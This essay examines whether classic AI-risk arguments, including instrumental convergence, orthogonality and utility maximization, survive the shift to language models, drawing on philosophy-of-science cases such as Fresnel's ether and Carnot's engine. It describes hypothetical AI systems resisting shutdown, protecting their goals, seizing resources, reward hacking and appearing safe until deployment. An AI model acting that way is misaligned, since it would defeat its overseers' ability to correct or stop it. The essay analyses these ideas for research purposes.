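# Which long-standing claims about AI risk would survive a change of AI paradigm

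## The classic arguments and the machines they were written about

Many researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, even human extinction, without anyone intending it. People now apply their reasoning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but most of it is older than those systems. A few writers developed it in detail between about 2000 and 2014, chiefly the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The computer scientist Stuart Russell restated it in 2019. Their case is known as the classic arguments for AI risk.

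The classic arguments about AI risk are usually about an agent with a goal, often a score that it tries to maximize. Engineers later built capable AI in a different way. An AI paradigm, or dominant way of building AI, determines where a system's abilities and goals come from, so an argument that suited one paradigm may hold only in part under the next, or fail. Philosophers of science have the same problem with old theories. One of their answers, selective realism, is to keep believing only the parts of a theory that were responsible for its successes.

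### The arguments in their authors' terms

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), contains the passage that Russell would quote more than half a century later. Wiener was thinking of real machines, including IBM's checkers programs. The ones that learned reviewed past games, changed the weight they gave to factors such as pieces won, and beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener worried that such machines work faster than their owners can follow. He imagined a bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way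 that destroys the country. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

Wiener's warning requires a machine whose purpose differs from what its operator really wants, and an operator who is too slow to intervene. It doesn't require a mathematically ideal agent. Wiener even remarked that von Neumann's theory of games, an ancestor of the later utility models, had little to do with how game-playing machines worked.

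*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) lists several "drives" that Omohundro expected in advanced systems of any design and almost any purpose, and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk on the same material, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot cannot play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores poorly by its own measure, and a robot able to work this out will act to prevent it. Extra resources would help its chess, so it has a reason to take them from others. It also has a reason to guard its goal, because it would play less chess in future if that goal changed. Omohundro defined an intelligent system only as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and said he did not care whether it ran on neural networks, theorem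 provers or genetic algorithms.

Omohundro did expect all these designs to end up as utility maximizers. Economists represent preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. For each available action, a utility maximizer multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Omohundro argued that a system whose preferences do not fit this pattern wastes resources by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. He thought a system able to rewrite itself would find and remove such faults.

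Yudkowsky wrote more about how designers fail to get the AI they intended. In a 2008 chapter, he imagined engineers who train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then give a powerful AI the goal of producing whatever the network classifies as a smile. He asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces." He called this kind of mistake a technical failure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes his explanation that the code "faithfully executes as you programmed it" but doesn't do what you think it does.

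The example was aimed at the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed that machines learn to recognize human happiness and take it as their value. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recognizer that tiny pictures would not fool. Yudkowsky answered that a network can easily tell two images apart and still might not sort them the way its designers meant. Whoever was right, the goal in this dispute comes from training data, so even in 2008 the classic authors were not thinking only of goals that a programmer types in.

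Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the two most general claims their names and standard wording. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, with no moral component. He noted in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping one's present goals, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom also thought that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build into a machine than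 human-like values.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the paperclip maximizer famous. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) retells the story of a superintelligent system that, given the task of making paperclips, converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists interference because interference means fewer paperclips. Asking for only a million does not help, because the system can never be certain of its count and keeps building equipment to check. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the system achieves what people asked for in a way that nobody wanted.

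In Russell's version, published in Scientific American, a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. In his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, he blamed the problem on what he called the standard model of AI research, in which people build machines to achieve a fixed objective. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn this from human behavior.

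The later authors share a chain of reasoning. A capable system has goals, and these differ a little from what people want, because human wishes are hard to state and harder to measure. People can switch the system off, change its goals or use resources it could use, so a system that pursues its goals well has reasons to work against them, and if it is capable enough, it succeeds. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) divide the case into four questions: why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would end in catastrophe, and why anyone would build and deploy them. The paperclip story doesn't address the last question. Bales and colleagues answer it by pointing to competition between companies and between governments, and to systems that appear safe during development and become dangerous afterwards.

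### Where machines get their abilities and goals

The simplest goal-directed machines work by feedback. In a thermostat, a metal strip expands as the room warms and cuts the current at a certain temperature. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this example in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. The strip makes the thermostat behave as if it were trying to keep the temperature steady and also enables it to do so, which means the engineer supplies the goal and the ability together.

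Much the same is true of hand-written rules. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, wrote procedures for searching ahead and rules for particular circumstances. The same code made the machine good at chess and made it act as though it wanted to win.

The expected-utility agent of the 2000s was a theoretical model. Burden describes how AI researchers generally had come to model systems as rational agents that maximize expected value, and how writers on AI risk adopted the same tools from decision theory. In this model, the utility function supplies the goal, and the agent is assumed to be able to choose well. Most of the classic arguments date from this period, when writers were reasoning about an idealized agent and had no machine of comparable ability to check it against.

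Reinforcement learning turned part of the idealization into working systems. The system tries something, a program returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make whatever earned more reward more likely. The designer doesn't have to specify how to do the task. Garfinkel gives the example of a simulated robot that cleans a house, with a single line of code that gives more reward for less dust. The robot starts by moving more or less at random and, over many rounds, becomes good at removing dust. It also throws out dusty valuables and rips open couch cushions to reach the dust inside, because its reward depends only on dust. The designer can add a term for throwing out the right objects, but will struggle to write code that identifies them. The amount of dust is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and scoring well by wrecking the furniture is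 called reward hacking.

After 2012, when large neural networks became practical, methods of this kind produced systems that played most Atari games at a human level and beat champions at Go and the video game Dota 2. These systems learned by trial and error, and whatever goals they had came from a reward that a person had chosen.

Language models start with pretraining, in which an algorithm has a neural network predict each next word in an enormous body of human writing and adjusts the network to give more probability to the word that actually follows. For example, given "She lifted the vase to dust the", a network that has processed enough writing will give "shelf" a much higher probability than "ceiling". If it continues the story, she will probably put the vase back where it was, even though nobody wrote a rule or a reward about vases. This imitative pretraining gives a model human-like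 knowledge and habits together. The same model can then add numbers, summarize a text or write a poem, depending on the instructions or examples in the user's prompt.

It is harder to say where such a model gets its goals, or whether it has any. Burden argues that it merely completes text in line with what it has seen and is not trying to do anything. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) finds vaguely human-like goals in the way these models handle conversation, and attributes them to imitation. Bostrom had named inheritance from a human template as one way to predict a machine's motives. He had in mind a digital copy of a human brain, whereas a pretrained model inherits more loosely, from a great many writers.

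More recently, AI companies have returned to reinforcement learning, now applying it after pretraining. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a pretrained model writes out long chains of reasoning on questions with checkable answers, as in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The check can be a program, a test or a judge. In the household example, engineers would take the model whose habits already include putting vases back and reward it for a low reading on a dust sensor. Its goals would then come from both pretraining and the sensor reward, and they may conflict. AI Frontiers likens this stage to the training of AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose strategies can be incomprehensible to people, and expects that it may pull models away from human-like behavior again. On that account, pretraining moved the machines away from the classic picture, and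 reinforcement learning has since moved them part of the way back.

### What the arguments assumed about the machine

The classic arguments contain all four assumptions that readers commonly attribute to them, but mostly in a weaker form. Readers take them to assume that the machine has an explicit utility function, that its goals are fixed from the start, that those goals are written in code, and that it is a single, unified agent.

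Omohundro called it critical that a system represent its utility function explicitly. He allowed that designers might at first leave the goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, but he expected the system to identify and clarify them as it improved itself. Yudkowsky used the broader idea of an optimization process, which is any system that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection qualifies, even though it has no explicit utility function.

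The classic arguments depend more on the assumption of fixed goals. Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. He listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it. But his argument starts with an agent that already has final goals. It doesn't cover the long period of training in which a neural network acquires them, when the network may have little to protect.

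In reinforcement learning, a programmer often writes the reward function, but the trained system can learn to pursue a goal that nobody wrote. Hibbard described the method as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, but trained systems do not divide so neatly. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept picking them up in places where there were no monsters.

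The chess robot and the paperclip maximizer are both single agents, but Omohundro and Bostrom also considered systems that are less unified. Omohundro observed that a collective can behave irrationally because each of its parts is rational in its own way. Bostrom imagined software agents that copy themselves and swap memories until they resemble a "functional soup", and suggested that it might then be better to track the goals than the individuals.

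### How the arguments had changed by 2020

People who worried about AI were revising their case before language models became prominent. Tom Adamczewski traced the change in 2019 while at the Future of Humanity Institute. He read *Superintelligence* as depending on a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Without that jump, no single system gets far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, and people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, including clumsy attempts at deception. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace no longer assumed a jump but still worried about AI systems with faulty goals. They argued that if such systems spread through the economy, human values could gradually lose influence over events. Other writers had turned to dangers that don't depend on faulty goals, such as deliberate misuse or a greater chance of war between major powers. Adamczewski found these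 newer arguments generally less detailed than the old ones.

It is unclear whether many individuals changed their minds. One reader of Adamczewski's summary pointed out that plenty of people already feared misuse in 2010, and that the community may simply have grown to include them.

Garfinkel also objected to the classic account of how machines get their goals. He supported work on AI safety and credited *Superintelligence* with drawing him into the field, but he told Lempel and colleagues that the classic authors wrongly treated ability and goals as separate projects, as if someone could build a superintelligence first and give it a purpose later. Nobody would sell a cleaning robot that shreds cushions, so engineers must get better at conveying what they want before they can build a useful robot. Progress on ability and progress on goals therefore happen together.

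Garfinkel also rejected an inference that many people draw from orthogonality, which is that because most possible goals are bad for humans, an advanced AI will probably have a bad one. He replied that most possible arrangements of an airplane's windows leave at least one open, yet airplanes fly with their windows shut because the people who build them don't choose at random. Bostrom's thesis doesn't support the inference either, because it concerns only what is possible.

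Garfinkel's reply is convincing where faults are easy to see, but he granted that it is weaker for subtle ones. An AI that plans cities might be good enough to deploy and still make mistakes that nobody would notice, and a system with acceptable goals in one environment might show different goals in another.

The claim of a sudden jump is about the pace of progress and could be true or false under any paradigm. Four other claims in the classic arguments depend more on how a machine acquires its goals.

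| Claim | What it states | What it seems to assume about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Maximization | A sufficiently capable AI will come to behave like a utility maximizer (Omohundro) | It has preferences that fit on one scale; it can find and remove its own inconsistencies, or others exploit them; it acts as one agent |
| Instrumental goals | Survival, resources and unchanged goals serve almost any final goal, so capable systems will tend to pursue them (Omohundro, Bostrom) | It has final goals that reach into the future; it can plan with itself in the picture; nothing in its goals or training counteracts the tendency |
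| Proxies | A machine that strongly pursues a slightly wrong purpose will produce results nobody wants (Wiener, Yudkowsky, Russell) | Some measure or stated purpose steers its behavior; it pursues that measure hard; people cannot correct it in time |
| Goals independent of intelligence | More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom) | Intelligence means skill at choosing means to ends; goals and abilities can vary separately; to predict bad goals, also that the way people build AI does not favor human-like ones |

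## How to separate what a new theory keeps from what it discards

Some assumptions behind the four claims in the table clearly do not fit a language model. The claims may still be true, because people sometimes reach a correct conclusion from a false assumption. This has happened several times in physics, and philosophers have argued for decades about how to tell which conclusions can be kept once an assumption is rejected.

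### Successful theories that turned out to be false

Scientific realists think we should believe that our best theories are at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can see, such as electrons. Their main argument is that these theories predict measurements very accurately, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theories were badly wrong. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, after Hilary Putnam's 1975 description of realism as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, Anjan Chakravartty describes it as the most powerful intuition on the realist side.

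In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan answered with a list of theories that were successful in their day but false. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Physicists explained heat by caloric, a fluid supposed to flow from hot bodies to cold ones, and light by the ether, an invisible medium supposed to carry light as air carries sound. None of these exists. Laudan thought he could find half a dozen such cases for every successful theory that described things that turned out to be real. If most successful theories of the past were false, today's probably are too, an argument known as the pessimistic meta-induction.

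The argument from Laudan's list is a weaker forecast than it looks. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the leading realist Stathis Psillos, notes that some theories on the list, such as the medical theory of the humors, had far less evidence than modern theories have. It also presents a statistical objection from the philosopher Peter Lewis. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 theories are true. All 20 make successful predictions, and so do 49 (5%) of the 980 false ones. Only 29% of the successful theories are then true, even though a true theory is twenty times as likely to succeed as a false one. Laudan's list might therefore show only that people have proposed many false theories.

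The same arithmetic is a problem for the no-miracles argument. A realist can't work out how likely a successful theory is to be true without some idea of how common true theories are, and nobody has an independent way to find out. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi picked 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them. But the pessimist doubts that the theories scientists accept today are true, and some of those in the sample may not have had time to fail.

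Laudan's examples are a stronger objection to realism as counterexamples than as grounds for predicting that current theories will turn out false. If the caloric theory could predict well even though caloric doesn't exist, success is not a reliable sign that a theory describes the world correctly. A few good cases are enough to show this, whatever the proportion of true theories. Realists therefore need another explanation of why these theories worked.

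### Fresnel's ether

Selective realists explain the success of discarded theories by separating the parts that were right from the parts that weren't. In 1900 the mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that the relations between things, which physicists express in equations, last from one theory to the next, while pictures of the things themselves are replaced. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989, and philosophers now call it structural realism. As James Ladyman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Worrall wanted to accept both the no-miracles argument and the lesson of Laudan's list. In his view, the old theories succeeded because their equations were right, though their descriptions of what the world contains may be wrong.

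Poincaré and Worrall both used the example of Augustin Fresnel, who worked on light in the early nineteenth century. Fresnel thought that light was a wave in an elastic ether, and he calculated how much of it a surface such as glass reflects. The answer depends on the direction in which the light vibrates. Picture a flat sheet that contains both the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the glass, which physicists call the plane of incidence. For light that vibrates at right angles to this plane, the formula is:

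reflected amplitude ÷ incoming amplitude = − sin(i − r) ÷ sin(i + r)

Here i is the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular, and r is the same angle for the ray inside the glass. The amplitude is the height of the wave, and the minus sign means the reflected wave is upside down. The energy in a wave is proportional to the square of its amplitude.

Suppose light in air hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees. Glass slows light by a factor of about 1.5, which bends the ray to about 28.1 degrees. The formula then gives sin 16.9° ÷ sin 73.1°, or about 0.30. Squaring that gives 0.09, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light. Fresnel's second formula, for light that vibrates within the plane of incidence, uses tangents instead of sines and gives less than 1% at the same angle. Polarized sunglasses use this difference to cut glare.

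In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light is a vibration of electric and magnetic fields. Physicists who use Maxwell's equations get the same two formulas. The reason is clear from a short derivation of the one with sines. Let the incoming wave have height 1, the reflected wave height a and the wave in the glass height b. The vibration just outside the surface must match the vibration just inside it, and the energy that reaches the surface must leave it again:

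1 + a = b

(1 − a²) cos i = 1.5 b² cos r

The factor of 1.5 appears because a wave of a given height carries 1.5 times as much energy per second through glass as through air. These two equations and the ordinary law of refraction give Fresnel's formula. Fresnel attributed the 1.5 to a denser ether inside glass, whereas in Maxwell's theory it comes from the way glass responds to an electric field. Both explanations give the same factor, so the formula's success was never good evidence for an elastic ether in particular.

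Worrall recognized that such exact survival is unusual. More often the old equation holds approximately, within certain limits. If a passenger walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train moving at 30, Newtonian physics puts the passenger's speed over the ground at 31. Einstein's relativity changes that figure by less than a trillionth of a meter per second, but near the speed of light the Newtonian rule fails badly. The philosopher John Norton (2026) adds in *The Proliferation of Scientific Realisms* that the approximation leaves out the most distinctive part of relativity, that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two events happened at the same time. An old theory can therefore survive as a good approximation and still be no guide to what is new in its successor.

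### Carnot's heat fluid

Philip Kitcher and Psillos divide theories by what each part contributes to explanation or prediction. Kitcher separated working posits, which scientists use in their explanations, from things they only presuppose. Psillos asked which claims a successful prediction needs, and called the others idle. On this version of selective realism, people should believe in the working parts, whether they are equations, mechanisms or objects.

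One of Psillos's main examples is the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who published a study of steam engines in 1824. Carnot treated heat as a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. He thought a steam engine gets work from heat dropping from the hot boiler to the colder surroundings, much as a mill gets work from falling water. He also considered a reversible engine, which can run backward, using work to carry heat from the surroundings to the boiler. He concluded that no engine running between the same two temperatures can get more work from the same amount of heat than a reversible one.

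Suppose some engine did do better. Its owner could use part of its work to drive the reversible engine backward and return all the heat to the boiler. Everything would be back where it started, with some work left over, and the owner could repeat this forever. Carnot assumed that nobody can get work from nothing, so he concluded that the better engine is impossible.

Physicists later found that heat is not a fluid and that an engine turns some of it into work. They kept Carnot's result and gave it a precise form. No engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − Tc/Th of its heat into work, where Th is the temperature of the hot source and Tc that of the cold surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 500 kelvins (227°C) and surroundings at 300 kelvins (27°C), the limit is 1 − 300/500, or 40%, so at least 60% of the heat goes into the surroundings.

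According to Psillos, Carnot's argument depended only on the impossibility of perpetual motion and didn't need the assumption that heat is conserved. Norton thinks Psillos is mistaken, and redoing the argument with energy conserved instead of heat supports Norton. Suppose a better engine turns 500 of the 1,000 joules into work and releases 500. Its owner uses 400 joules of the work to run the reversible engine backward, which takes 600 joules of heat from the surroundings and returns 1,000 to the boiler. This leaves the boiler unchanged, while the owner has 100 joules of work left over and the surroundings have lost 100 joules of heat. Total energy is conserved, so the rule against getting work from nothing doesn't forbid the better engine.

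Carnot reached a contradiction only because he believed, falsely, that an engine releases as much heat as it takes in. When William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, rebuilt the theory in the 1850s without that belief, he kept Carnot's conclusion but needed a new principle, supported by experience, to derive it. That principle, now known as the second law of thermodynamics, rules out a machine whose only effect is to turn heat from its surroundings into work.

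### Hindsight and other objections

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher critical of realism, objected in 2006 that selective realists use hindsight to decide which parts of a past theory made it successful. They rely on current physics both to identify those parts in Fresnel's theory and to judge that his formula is true. Stanford argued that the two judgments are bound to agree, so their agreement is not evidence for realism.

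Psillos replies that historians can study an old theory by itself, find the assumptions that produced its successes, and only then ask whether later scientists kept them. His example is Mercury's orbit, which slowly turns. Newton's theory explains 531 arcseconds of this turning per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) by the pull of the other planets. Einstein knew that this success came from Newton's law of attraction, regardless of what replaced that law, and he made sure his own theory would reproduce it as an approximation.

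The reply works well for past changes of theory but helps much less with predicting what will survive the next one. Norton and Jonathan Bain traced theories of the electron from its discovery in 1897 to modern particle physics and found that one formula, which describes the electron's energy, stayed remarkably stable throughout. But J. J. Thomson, who identified the electron, could not have known which part would last.

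Surviving a change of theory also doesn't by itself show that an idea is true. Stemeroff (2022) observes that unless the surviving structure represents something real, a critic could treat its survival as merely a matter of scientific practice. Psillos answers that the surviving parts also keep producing successful predictions inside the new theories, and that the best explanation is that they are roughly true. This answer applies only to ideas with a record of successful predictions.

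The standard history of Fresnel's formulas is also wrong in places, and Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, calls it "badly distorted". Maxwell believed in an ether that carries light, though philosophers often write as if he had replaced it with a field that needs no medium. His followers did not give up the ether before 1905, when Einstein declared it superfluous, as Torretti (2007) also notes in *Getting rid of the Ether*. These corrections change the date of the break with the ether, but physicists still went on using the formulas after it, and Wright agrees that the formulas support structural realism.

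Wright's other point, which matters more for the method, is that Fresnel's formulas hold only in particular circumstances. Very intense laser light, for example, can change how a material responds to it, and physicists then need additional theory. Anyone who claims that a law has survived should therefore state the conditions under which it holds.

Other critics look for successful predictions that scientists derived from false assumptions. *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism* (Lyons, 2016) describes how the astronomers Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each predicted where to find Neptune. Both assumed that its orbit was far more elongated than it is, that its orbital period was more than 50 years longer, and that its mass was at least twice the actual value. The paper also discusses Johann von Soldner, who predicted in 1801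 that a massive body would bend the path of passing starlight. The bending of starlight later became a famous test of Einstein's theory of gravity, but Soldner had derived it by treating light as a stream of particles with mass.

Peter Vickers and Mario Alai have proposed a rule for such cases. If an assumption helps to produce a prediction only because it implies a weaker statement, and the weaker statement would have been enough, the realist has no reason to believe the stronger one. For Neptune, the weaker statement is roughly that something was pulling on Uranus from a certain direction. A heavy planet far away pulls about as hard as a lighter one nearby, so the astronomers' errors partly cancelled out. The rule is useful but has no natural stopping point. Vickers worried that a realist could keep finding weaker statements until only abstract mathematics was left.

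Norton's objection to selective realism is more general. Evidence is the only reason to believe any part of a theory, and scientists usually have some evidence for every part, including those that later prove wrong. If selective realists merely follow the evidence, he argues, they add nothing to ordinary scientific reasoning. If they guarantee that the parts they choose will last, they go beyond what any evidence can support. Selective realists also disagree about which parts to choose. Structural realists trust relations and doubt objects, whereas Ian Hacking trusted objects that experimenters can manipulate, such as electrons, and doubted the theories that describe them.

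Norton's objection counts against any general recipe for finding permanent truths. Vickers has a more modest aim. He thinks a realist can answer Laudan just by showing that a particular false assumption was not essential to a particular success, without settling which parts of the theory deserve belief. This is also the useful task for AI risk, where the question is usually whether an argument depends on a specific assumption, such as an explicit utility function.

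### Three tests for claims about AI

Selective realism explains why false theories predicted so well. The classic arguments about AI had predicted very little when Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote them, because the machines they described did not exist, so there was no record of success to explain. If a claim from these arguments still follows from assumptions that fit a language model, it doesn't depend on the old picture of the machine, but it could still be false.

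Hindsight is also a bigger problem here than in physics. After looking at today's systems, a defender of the classic arguments can decide that whatever doesn't fit was never essential, while a critic can decide that it was. The original texts limit this somewhat. For example, Omohundro clearly attached importance to an explicit utility function, but that doesn't settle whether his conclusions need one.

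Three tests follow from the physics cases, and a claim can pass one and fail another:

1. Does the conclusion still follow without the assumption?
2. Does the predicted behavior appear in systems that lack the assumed feature?
3. Does the claim still rule anything out?

Testing whether the conclusion still follows means going through the argument without the assumption. Sometimes the remaining steps are enough, as they were for Fresnel's formula without an elastic ether. If they leave a gap, as they did in Carnot's argument, someone has to supply a new premise and evidence for it, because an imaginable replacement doesn't make the conclusion safe. Omohundro, for instance, expected an AI to remove its own inconsistencies by rewriting itself. If a system can't rewrite itself, a defender of his conclusion would have to show that something else removes the inconsistencies, perhaps training or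 competition.

Observing behavior is the most direct of the tests, but the behavior is easy to misread. Soldner was right that starlight bends, but for the wrong reason. Astronomers could tell his theory from Einstein's because Einstein's gives about twice as much bending. A language model might likewise resist a shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off, as in the classic arguments, or because its training text included many stories about robots that fight for their lives. Researchers need situations in which the two explanations lead to different behavior, such as one where a shutdown wouldn't interfere with the task.

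If the behavior doesn't appear, that may not settle much either. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. They need further assumptions to get a prediction from it, and when the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of the assumptions could be wrong. Most of the classic claims are about systems capable enough to plan well. If a weak system doesn't act to preserve itself, the claim about self-preservation may be false, or the system may be too weak for the claim to apply.

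Removing assumptions from a claim makes it more general, and a claim that is general enough fits anything that happens. This is a common complaint about the whole subject of AI risk, and the AI company Mechanize made a version of it in a 2025 essay about what it called unfalsifiable stories of doom. The fears are much older than computers. In Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a nation destroys its machines after a scholar argues that they will evolve and eventually replace humans. The worry may have lasted through steam engines, utility maximizers and chatbots because it is right about all of them, or because it is too vague for evidence about any of them to contradict it.

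Thermodynamics is a good example of an abstract theory that still makes testable claims. *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that some nineteenth-century physicists liked it because they could use it without knowing the hidden causes of heat. Carnot's limit on efficiency applies to steam engines, car engines and engines that nobody has invented, whatever they are made of. An engine that ran between 500 and 300 kelvins and turned 45% of its heat into work would refute it, because the limit at those temperatures is 40%.

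The comparison proves that a claim can be very general and still have content, but not that the claims about AI risk have any. Engineers can measure heat and temperature, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI is "sufficiently capable" in the sense the classic arguments require. Omohundro also expected the drives he described only where nobody had explicitly counteracted them. If a defender can always answer that a well-behaved system was too weak, or that its training must have counteracted the drive, no observation could count against the claim.

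The remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a claim should hold, as physicists do when they specify how intense light can be before Fresnel's formulas fail. For example, someone could predict that, among models with the same safety training, better planners will more often interfere with a shutdown that would stop them from finishing a task. The prediction would be wrong if researchers found no such trend across a wide range of planning ability. Intermediate predictions like this matter all the more because no one could wait to confirm the final one, human extinction.

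Claims about what is possible are harder to test in this way. A well-behaved AI is no evidence against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows for good goals as well as bad ones. People often infer from the thesis that advanced AI will probably have harmful goals. Observations can count against that forecast because it rules something out.

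## Whether capable AI must behave like a utility maximizer

Omohundro expected every advanced AI design to end up maximizing a utility function. A theorem supports this claim, but only for agents whose preferences are consistent in four particular ways. People disagree about whether a capable AI's preferences would have to meet these conditions.

### The expected-utility theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number for each outcome is enough to predict an agent's choices among gambles. They needed four conditions, or axioms:

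- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent meets all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

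expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities.

The continuity axiom gives a way to find the numbers. Suppose an AI that orders supplies would rather have a parcel today than tomorrow, and tomorrow rather than never. If "today" has a utility of 1 and "never" has a utility of 0, and the AI is indifferent between guaranteed delivery tomorrow and a gamble with a 90% chance of today and a 10% chance of never, then "tomorrow" has a utility of 0.9. These utilities also determine choices the AI has not yet faced. A courier who delivers today 60% of the time and tomorrow otherwise has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. A second courier, who delivers today 97% of the time and otherwise loses the parcel, has an expected utility of 0.97, so an AI that meets the axioms must choose the second courier.

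The AI doesn't have to store these numbers or calculate with them. It only has to choose as if it did. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that an agent can satisfy every axiom while both its beliefs and its aims are terrible. The theorem also doesn't show that any real agent satisfies the axioms.

### Money pumps

The usual reason to expect that a capable AI would satisfy them is the coherence argument:

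1. An agent that violates the axioms will accept some series of offers that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. Training, competition or the agent's own self-correction removes such losses from capable agents.
3. Capable agents therefore satisfy the axioms and behave like utility maximizers.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $10 to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with A. A broker sells it a switch to C, then to B, then back to A. The agent has its original supplier again and is $30 poorer, although it preferred each switch to staying put. After 100 rounds it has lost $3,000. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump.

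A purchasing agent with a memory might notice that it is being money-pumped and stop trading. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has therefore designed money pumps meant to work on agents that plan ahead. Cyclic preferences are hard to defend in any case. The coherence argument for completeness is weaker, since an agent that has no preference between two things doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

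### Gaps in an agent's preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without suffering sure losses. Suppose an AI manages a research fund. Option A is a malaria study with a budget of $1,000,000, A-minus is the same study with $999,000, and B is a study of coral reefs. The AI prefers A to A-minus, but it has no preference between B and either version of the malaria study.

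Having no preference between A and B is different from valuing them equally. If the AI valued them equally, it would have to prefer B to A-minus, because it prefers A to A-minus, and it doesn't. No utility function fits this pattern, because it would have to assign the same value to A and B, and the same value to B and A-minus, but a higher value to A than to A-minus.

The gap could expose the AI to a money pump. Someone offers B in exchange for A, and the AI may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. The same person then offers A-minus in exchange for B, and the AI may accept again. It would then have the malaria study it started with, minus $1,000. Thornley's solution is to add a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The AI turned down A when it took B, so it refuses A-minus and keeps the coral study. By its own standards it is no worse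 off than when it started, and it still has the gap.

Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that agents must either maximize expected utility or suffer sure losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the axioms of their utility theorem. Money-pump arguments for those axioms need further assumptions about how an agent chooses, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule violates one of them.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent has a reason to close the gaps in its preferences. They treat the agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. In the fund's case, one member might care about malaria and another about reefs. Some future offers would help the malaria study greatly but harm the reefs slightly, and others would do the reverse. With vetoes, the committee would refuse them all. If its members agree in advance to accept both kinds, each can expect to gain,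 and a committee that makes enough of these agreements ends up ranking everything on one scale.

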